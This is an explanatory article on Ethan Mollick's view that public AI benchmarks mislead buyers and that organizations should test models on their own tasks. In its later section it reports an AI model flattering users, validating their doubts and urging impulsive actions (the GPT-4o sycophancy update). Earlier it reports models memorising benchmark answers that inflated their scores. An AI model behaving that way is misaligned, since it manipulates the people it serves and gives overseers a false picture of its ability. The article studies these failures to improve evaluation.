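# Ethan Mollick on AI Benchmarks and Why Organizations Should Run Their Own Tests

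## Background: how AI models are tested and what Mollick proposes

Ethan Mollick, who studies artificial intelligence at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that organizations rely too much on public test scores when they choose an AI model, and should also test models on their own work. An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Several companies sell competing models and replace them often. Few buyers have time to try them all, so many go by scores on the public tests, called benchmarks.

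### Benchmarks, scores and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam. One question in MMLU-Pro, a popular exam of this type, asks for the approximate mean cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and offers ten answers; the right one is just under 1,000 cubic centimeters. A program checks the model's answers against a key and reports the percentage correct. Random guessing would score about 10%. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, a November 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that he had no idea what a correct answer to the *Homo erectus* question shows.

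Other benchmarks assign pieces of work, such as dividing the footwear market into segments by type of customer. There are many good and bad ways to do that and no answer key, so somebody has to read and grade the result. For GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts with an average of 14 years in their industries wrote projects that would take a human expert four to seven hours. Both models and people did the projects. A separate group of experts then graded the results blind, without knowing which model or person had produced them, and spent more than an hour on each question.

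Websites turn the scores into rankings. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, for example, ranked 238 models in November 2026 by their accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 96.4% down to 25.2%. Some publishers merge several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines six weighted tests in its Decision Index, including one that uses 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers. The weights affect the order, so a model that is good with documents will rise if documents count for more.

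Developers use the same benchmark scores to sell their models. The research group Epoch AI collected the GPQA scores that companies reported for their own models, mostly from release papers, company blog posts and model documentation. Mollick complains that buyers then choose models based on such scores, if they look at benchmarks at all.

A score can also change, or stop being useful, for reasons unrelated to how well a model would do the buyer's job. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, which can raise the model's score without improving its ability. This is a constant risk because many benchmarks are public, including their answer keys. Saturation occurs when the best models score so near the top of a test that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions in GPQA, is nearly saturated. People with PhDs in the relevant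 field answer about 65% of it correctly, according to *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), well below the leading models.

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and the same model can answer differently on the next run. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 100 times and found inconsistencies that a single run would have hidden. Whether a model passes therefore depends partly on whether the tester requires the right answer every time or only most of the time.

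A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software around it that provides tools, files and instructions. In a February 2026 guide in One Useful Thing, Mollick gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which answers questions in a chat window but can write and test software on its own for hours inside Claude Code, a harness for programmers.

### Mollick and his work

Mollick, an associate professor of management, came to this subject from business research. He has a doctorate from MIT's Sloan School and co-founded a startup before his academic career. According to the Wharton School's *Ethan Mollick* profile, he studies the effects of AI on work, entrepreneurship and education, and advises numerous organizations. He and Lilach Mollick, his co-author on many papers, co-directed Wharton's generative AI lab, which does research and builds prototypes. By July 2026 the Wharton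 Generative AI Labs listed him as faculty director and Lilach Mollick as senior fellow and co-founder.

He reaches a wider public through his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, where he reviews new models and, every few months, publishes a guide to which AI to use. He has also written two general books on AI. *Co-Intelligence* (2024) came out when using AI meant talking to a chatbot. *Co-Existence*, published on October 20, 2026, is about agents, which are systems that people give whole tasks to.

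### The jagged frontier

Mollick's case against choosing by average score draws on the jagged frontier, an idea that he and his co-authors introduced in 2023. The term describes the uneven boundary of AI ability, where tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on different sides. The idea comes from an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) marked its publication in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

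The experiment involved 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial consulting roles. Each first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, access to OpenAI's GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good instructions for it.

About half of them, 385 people, worked on tasks that pretests had shown to be within GPT-4's abilities. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and complete 18 steps toward launching it, from brainstorming and market analysis to writing a press release. Three human graders scored each answer from 1 to 10.

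The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to lie outside the frontier. They had to advise a hypothetical chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed how to read the figures. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions and all the material.

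| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the frontier: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside the frontier: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Outside the frontier: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Outside the frontier: coherence rating | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that were 32% better in quality on average. (The 2023 working paper had put the quality gain above 40%.) On the business case, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to make a correct recommendation than those without it. They also finished sooner, and their answers were rated more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

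The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the shoe answers. This was an early use of an AI judge, an AI model that grades the output of other models or, as here, of people. GPT-4's scores also showed that AI had helped, but they were much higher than the human graders' scores. Consultants who worked without AI averaged 7.10 from GPT-4 and 4.38 from the human graders. In GPT-4's scores, the gain from AI was 17% to 19%.

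The experiment is limited as evidence about models because it measured people working with AI, whereas most benchmarks measure a model alone. It also included only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers had designed to defeat GPT-4. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing in 2023 that finding such a task had not been easy. The experiment showed that a familiar-looking task could be beyond the model's ability and that skilled professionals often failed to notice, but it did not estimate how common such tasks were.

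The numbers are also out of date, since they describe GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) counted 180 models now better than GPT-4 was at its release, 19 of which can run on a phone. He still finds the frontier jagged. He wrote that AI had gone from terrible to superhuman at mathematics in the 30 months between his books, while its long-form writing had stayed weak.

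The gaps have also changed in kind. In November 2026, after using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors. He had asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless, and the model did not identify this problem until he complained. Tests scored against an answer key can't easily detect this kind of gap.

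An average score hides how much a model's performance varies between kinds of work, which is a problem for buyers when the frontier is jagged. Suppose two models each average 80% across ten kinds of work. The first scores 80% on all ten, while the second scores 95% on eight and 20% on the other two. A leaderboard would show a tie, but a firm whose work falls among the eight should choose the second model, and a firm that needs either of the other two should avoid it. The average is still a reasonable first guess for a buyer who knows nothing else.

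Real differences between leading models are usually smaller than in this invented case, but GDPval found the same pattern in 2025. The best models beat human experts at software development but lost easily to pharmacists and industrial engineers. ChatGPT did better than Claude as a sales manager but worse as a financial advisor.

### From ten hours of use to a job interview

Mollick arrived at his present advice in stages. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a dated collection of Mollick's remarks on his weblog, and together with the newsletter it gives the sequence:

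- March 2024: Mollick remarked that fewer than 5% of the people in the groups he addressed had spent the ten hours it takes to know a GPT-4-class model, a figure he described to Stanford Seed (2024) as a loose rule of thumb.
- July 2024: In One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly* he suggested that people and organizations keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI cannot quite do yet, and try them again whenever a model changes.
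- December 2024: In a week when OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Google's Gemini came out, he challenged firms to say whether they had people who immediately ran the new models through the firm's own validated benchmarks.
- May 2025: In One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work* he gave the job of building those benchmarks to what he calls the Lab, a central in-house team of subject experts and technologists.
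- November 2025: He compared choosing a model to hiring, and told organizations to put the candidates through a rigorous "job interview" on realistic work.

The December 2024 challenge requires staff, whereas the first two pieces of advice require only time and a notebook. Mollick asked whether a firm had assigned people to the task, including non-technical people, and whether it had updated any plans or goals because of what they found. He presented the question as a test of how seriously a firm takes AI, and added that no one else was going to do this work for organizations. He was describing an organization-specific test, which is a repeatable test built from the tasks and judgments that an organization will give to AI. In May 2025, he explained more fully why he thought outsiders could not supply one. AI companies, he wrote, release models without knowing how best to use them, and know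 even less about a particular customer's industry.

He has become stricter about how formal such a test has to be. In May 2025 he thought it fine for an in-house team to settle some complex questions by "vibes alone." Vibes-based testing is his informal method, in which an experienced user judges a model by their impression of its answers to familiar prompts. He had just tested Manus, an AI agent, this way by giving it the plans and finances of a fictional startup and reading its response. Six months later he told organizations that they could not rely on vibes to learn how a model behaves across their work. His reason was that a company may use one model for thousands of tasks, so a small weakness in financial analysis, or a steady lean toward risky advice, could recur thousands of times.

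Mollick still sees value in public benchmarks. He thinks that, taken together, they appear to measure some underlying ability and clearly show that it is rising. In October 2026 he illustrated the rise with the evaluation group METR's measure of how much human work a model could do from a single prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. The figure went from minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, after which METR said that its methods could no longer measure the newest models accurately. But the few individual benchmarks he considers robust cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, which leaves buyers who care about writing or business advice with little guidance.

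Mollick considers vibes good enough for a person choosing a model for daily use. In his July 2026 guide in One Useful Thing, he tells readers to give an agent a real task from their own lives and look carefully at the result. But he thinks an organization that deploys AI at scale needs to test models systematically on its own work, and to repeat the tests several times a year as new models arrive.

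## What a public benchmark score can tell a buyer

Mollick's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, in One Useful Thing, lists several faults in public benchmarks. Some models have trained on the answers. Nobody knows what some questions measure, a percentage point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, and the tests contain many errors. Few good tests cover writing, business advice or empathy. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports most of these complaints but also shows that the scores are good enough for some decisions.

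### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, shows how contamination happens. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It doesn't see the tests that decide whether it passes. But the projects, including the programmers' fixes, are public, and many AI companies train their models on such code.

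OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected code and its line numbers when it was given only a problem's ID.

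OpenAI also has some evidence that remembered answers raised a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it in its written reasoning. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by about the same amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the preceding six months.

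OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people trust, but Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

Test makers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reports top scores only on tasks outside its public set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Keeping questions private does not stop a company from training on very similar tasks, deliberately or by chance.

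### Errors in the tests

OpenAI also checked whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified were fair. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned, such as a function name, so correct repairs without that detail failed.

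That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore have trouble scoring much above 84%, which supports Mollick's point that the top score on some tests may be unachievable.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these faults raise scores, because a test that checks too little will pass an incomplete repair. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that it passed.

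Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

### What the questions measure

Besides the *Homo erectus* question, Mollick cites one from MMLU-Pro that asks for the place name in the title of a 1979 live album by the rock band Cheap Trick. A correct answer suggests that the model knows this fact, but it is much less clear what it shows about the model's value to a hospital or an insurer. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, which is the extent to which a score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure.

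In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness," for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity.

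A test can mislead even if it contains no errors. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. In their review, Bean and colleagues warn that a good score on it would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

The review is a limited guide for buyers because it covers research papers only up to 2024, so it misses the newest tests, and it gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as the few that appear in product launches. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

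Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argued on Epoch's podcast that a high score shows a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark, unless it has trained on the test. A model that does well on GPQA, for example, can answer other self-contained science questions of that level, but its score doesn't establish that it can do a scientist's job. By the same reasoning, a high score on MMLU-Pro shows that a model is good at exam questions on many subjects.

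This reading is of little help to buyers whose work resembles no benchmark. Burnham agrees with Mollick that tests outside mathematics, science and coding have been rare, and he finds the existing tests of creative writing neither deep nor compelling. Coverage of office work is improving. APEX-Agents sets tasks in corporate law, management consulting and investment banking, and an AI judge marks each answer against a detailed list of points, such as whether a data breach violated a particular clause in a contract. That works for advice with identifiable right answers, but such a list is harder to write for a tactful letter to a grieving customer.

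### What a percentage point is worth

Mollick complains that benchmark scores are uncalibrated, so we don't know whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%. A model at 84% gets 16 questions in 100 wrong, so one more correct answer removes about 6% of its errors. A model at 40% gets 60 wrong, so one more correct answer removes less than 2%.

By that measure the first step is bigger, but neither fraction shows which step is harder, because that depends on the questions that are left. The last 16 might be much harder than the others, or several of them might have wrong answers in the key.

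A one-point difference may also be chance. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, one point is about two questions. If a model would answer 85% of such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on a random set of 198 is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points, so its score could be five points too high or too low. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

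### Repeated runs and different harnesses

A single percentage also doesn't show how consistent a model is. The first Prompting Science Report ran each question 100 times and counted it as passed if the model was right every time, at least 90 times or at least 51 times, depending on the standard. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did far better by the loosest standard than by the strictest. The wording of the request mattered too, but unpredictably. Opening with "please" instead of "I order you" helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the effects largely canceled out across the test.

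Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The drop from best-case to consistent performance was at least 7.6 percentage points for every model, and 80.1 for the worst.

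These numbers are not error rates for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that works mainly with text has less to worry about. But consistency matters to any firm that automates a process. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a process that needs 20 correct answers in a row will succeed only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

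The harness can affect a score even more than the choice of runs. ARC Prize uses two harnesses to test models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal itself. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

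| Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the second from ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

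OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement featured the 99.9%. Many people then compared it with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out the mismatch and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

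OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and that the standard harness limited its model's performance. The point is reasonable, since customers can turn on the same settings. Both scores are valid, but a buyer should give more weight to the one from the harness closer to the software the firm will use, and should never compare scores from different harnesses as if only the model had changed.

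### When a test runs out

Even a fair test can't usefully rank models that all score near the maximum. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed five recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all at 98.5%, on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, their scores ranged from 91.3% to 95.8%.

Burnham argues that a saturated test still shows what models can now do. It also means that any of the leading models will probably manage that kind of task, so a buyer can choose by price. Mollick reports that a correct answer on GPQA used to cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

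METR tried to avoid saturation by measuring task length, which in principle has no upper limit. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's score is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

In practice, the measure depends on having tasks that are long enough. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of the longest ones, the results no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Mollick writes that the measure "ran out" after the 17-hour result, and that other studies suggest 17 weeks of work or more. At 40 hours a week, that would be 680 hours, 40 times as long, so how far the best models have advanced is now very uncertain.

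### The case for public scores

Despite these faults, Mollick's view that benchmarks together track an underlying ability has a statistical basis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have different questions, authors and flaws. A common factor would explain this pattern and make a combined score more informative than most of the individual scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure that factor. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

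score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch finds the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all the known scores at once. Since many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, the index can compare models that never took the same test, and it remains usable after individual tests saturate.

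The curve Epoch chose also gives one possible answer to the calibration problem. It implies that, on any single benchmark, going from 84% to 85% takes about 1.8 times as much extra capability as going from 40% to 41%. That ratio follows from the curve's shape, not from independent evidence about which questions are harder.

Epoch AI's staff also defend benchmarks on practical grounds. Tom Adamczewski, who develops them there, says people will always want a quick way to compare a new model with the old ones and would be much worse off with no tests at all. Burnham says this is close to a golden age of benchmarking, because capable models give the tests more to measure.

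Adamczewski and Burnham disagree about how much people can learn about the wider world from the scores. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed. He suspects that long, messy, real-world work is inherently hard to turn into a test. Burnham replied that people had expected more from benchmarks than they should have, and that AI's effects have been large.

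#### Is progress "exponential"?

Mollick could be accused of inconsistency, because he calls the tests flawed and then uses them to argue that AI ability is growing exponentially. He does consider METR's benchmark and ARC-AGI better than most. But the objection still calls for an explanation of how a trend can be reliable when a ranking isn't.

A large rise in a benchmark score can show real improvement even if many of the tasks are broken. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are broken and, in the worst case, that the early model passed only sound tasks while the later one passed every broken task. The later model must still have passed sound tasks amounting to at least 50.3% of the benchmark, compared with 23.3% for the early model. So the broken tasks can't explain away the improvement, but they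 could easily reverse the order of two current models that are three points apart.

Combining tests helps further because unrelated errors tend to cancel out, though errors that affect many tests in the same direction remain. If companies train their models on material that resembles most of the popular benchmarks, all the scores will rise by more than the models' ability on other work improves. Burnham says it is unclear how much of the recent progress comes from this kind of training.

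"Rising" is a safer claim than "exponential," because a percentage score stops at 100 and can't keep doubling. The clearest evidence for exponential growth is METR's measure of task length, which by Mollick's count doubled eight times between the release of GPT-4 and the end of the series, from four minutes to 17 hours. This is strong evidence about the tasks METR used, at a 50% success rate. A firm that needs its AI to succeed 99% of the time would have to give it much shorter tasks, and the growth rate for other kinds of work could differ.

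### Making a shortlist

A buyer can reasonably use public scores to decide which models to try. A model that trails the leaders by 30 points on a test close to the buyer's own work is probably not worth trying. Models within a few points of each other should count as tied, and a cheaper one may be worth including. If no benchmark resembles the work, a combined index is a sensible starting point. The scores are more trustworthy when the questions are private and when every model used the same kind of harness.

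Buyers can also use scores to quickly spot new models worth trying, but they can't tell from scores alone which shortlisted model will suit the job. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet Mowshowitz found that most user feedback on Astra was negative. He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted it to do.

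## Trying a model by hand

Scores can produce a shortlist, but someone then has to use the models on it. Mollick's own way of doing this is vibes-based testing, and his November 2025 post in One Useful Thing describes it in enough detail to copy:

1. Keep a stock of prompts. Mollick has dozens. He asks for JavaScript for "the control panel of a starship in the distant future," for video games and for challenging poems, and he gives models academic papers to analyze.
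2. Give the same prompts to each new model.
3. Read the answers for errors, for similarity to every other model's answers, and for themes and biases that keep returning.
4. Try again whatever earlier models could not do.

The last step uses the impossibility list. In July 2024, Mollick gave creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery as an example of an entry, as quoted by Willison. The best entries are tasks that models can almost do, since a task far beyond every model will give the same result with each new release.

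### Reading a short answer

One of Mollick's prompts asks for a paragraph about a person who was told they had ten thousand words left in their lifetime, and who is now down to 47 and holding their newborn child. He gave the prompt to four models in November 2025.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he considered the weakest of the four, miscounted the words. GPT-5 Thinking counted them correctly, but he found that its fiction tended to use complex metaphors at the expense of coherence, and he doubted that anyone would use all 47 words. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, wrote some interesting phrases, but its story didn't quite make sense. He thought Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answer showed why people often consider it a strong writer.

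Only the word count can be checked objectively. The other judgments are one person's reading of a short paragraph, and another reader might prefer the metaphors. This subjectivity hardly matters to someone choosing a writing assistant for themselves, because the model has to suit their own taste.

### Judging an agent's work

Agents produce far more than a paragraph, so their work is harder to judge. For his May 2025 test of Manus, an agent based on Claude, Mollick took the description and finances of a fictional startup from a business simulation that he and his colleagues had built at Wharton. Teams of students had needed dozens of hours to complete the simulation. He gave Manus only a checklist of business-model elements to analyze as guidance.

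Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that, after a couple of prompts, Manus had made a website, a slide deck, a test of the financial assumptions and a 45-page analysis of the business model. He judged the analysis very solid, with far fewer mistakes than he would expect from talented students. But Manus was poor at generating images and tended to extrapolate answers without asking him. The exercise gave him a baseline for later agents.

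Mollick could judge this work well because he knew what students produced from the same materials. But he also knew that an AI had written it, and he reported no second opinion.

#### The travel-time map

In June 2026 Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to make an isochrone map, which shows how far a person can travel in a given time. The first one, from 1881, showed journeys from London. Mollick wanted a version that used real data, let him pick various cities, and included flights, trains, driving and walking. He had tried this task before, and no earlier model had done it even halfway usefully.

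Fable worked for several hours. It started other AI agents to do research, and together they collected more than 2,200 flights, rail schedules, and road speeds for different countries from academic papers. Mollick noticed that many remote places, such as Greenland, had only estimated travel times, and told Fable to find real ones. Fable then set up groups of agents that checked each other's results, and worked out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific.

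Mollick could not see how Fable had made hundreds of smaller choices, because the software did not show him the details. He wrote in One Useful Thing that the process would have been too long to be worth following. He compared himself to a patron who commissions a work, pays for it and judges the result.

After his essay, *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, readers soon reported faults that he had not mentioned. One said that the map showed most of northwestern Canada as reachable by road, although Google Maps shows hardly any roads there. Another said that it included flights in their region that had never existed, and that it placed immigration checks at the last airport of a journey instead of the first one in the country. The comments are anonymous, but they show why a general inspection is a weak check on detailed research,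 since people who know a region can spot errors that look plausible to everyone else.

#### The business and the Auden course

Five months later Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

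Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money and fail to give them something of quality, so he didn't learn whether the model could run the business it had planned.

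The faults in the Auden course were matters of taste. After Mollick rejected the joyless first version and asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice that took no account of what Auden had said about them. Fable had used critic agents to go over every word and fact-checkers to compare claims with sources, but it caught none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick complained.

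He was not sure whether to blame the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to specify what he wanted. This uncertainty is common in hand testing, because the person who judges the answer also wrote the prompt.

### The otter on a plane

Mollick's best-known test began by accident. He recalls in *The recent history of AI in 32 otters* (2025) that he was on a plane with his teenage daughter, trying out an image generator while the wifi wasn't working. Otters were her favorite animal, so he typed "otter on a plane using wifi." The resulting thread went viral, and he kept giving the prompt to new image models.

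The prompt was useful because anyone could judge the result at a glance and the model had to combine several unrelated things sensibly. The images improved quickly from 2022 and were nearly perfect by April 2025. That November, Mollick called the test too easy and asked the video model Sora 2 for 1960s documentary footage of a band's last concert before an "incident with the swarm of otters."

In early 2026 Mollick asked a video model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for a documentary about what otters think of his Otter Test. He found the first result nearly perfect, with one mispronunciation. In October 2026 he announced that the test "has fallen." Personal prompts can become saturated just as benchmarks can, so they need to be replaced regularly.

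A famous prompt can also become contaminated, either because examples of it spread online or because a developer deliberately trains for it. Willison's own standard test is to ask for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he argued that he would catch a developer who trained for it, because he would test any suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles.

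A careful check of that kind takes a lot of work. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026), Willison describes one by Dylan Castillo, who combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models. Castillo used two more models to help evaluate the 1,008 drawings.

Testing with private material is an easier defense. Wharton had never put its simulation online, so Manus could not have learned the answers from the public internet. A buyer can likewise test with an old report or last year's budget. The material stays private only if the AI company doesn't train on it. Mollick wrote in May 2025 that no major model trains on data from enterprise accounts or programming interfaces, but anyone using a personal account should check its terms first.

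### When testers' unease was right

An episode at OpenAI supports Mollick's claim that vibes can sometimes succeed where benchmarks fail. In April 2025, the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Its experts spent significant time talking to each new model before launch, in what they called "vibe checks," and some said this one "felt" slightly off.

The model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users instead of being honest with them, when it released the update.

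The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches because of such impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

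The testers noticed a problem but did not explicitly identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. They were also experienced model designers, with much more practice than most buyers. And one episode isn't enough to tell how often such unease is a false alarm.

### When users' confidence was wrong

The strongest evidence against trusting impressions comes from a randomized trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI for.

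The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. They typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models, well above the ten hours Mollick once recommended, so familiarity alone did not make their impressions accurate. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

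The slowdown is now an outdated estimate of AI's effect on programmers. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured later, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
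| Measured later, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably saving time by then. The results likely understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

The developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more here than the slowdown. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers." It remains wary of what users report. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR looked at seven people who, on two or more questions, reported that AI had increased the value of their work at least tenfold. It could see public results from two of them and concluded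 that both were overstating the gain.

The trial shows that a user who wants to know whether AI saves time should measure how long some tasks take with and without it. It measured time, not the quality of answers, so it doesn't show that Mollick is wrong about which model writes better.

### Why more voters may not help

Asking many people for their impressions does not necessarily solve the problem. On Chatbot Arena, anyone could enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turned the votes into a widely followed ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

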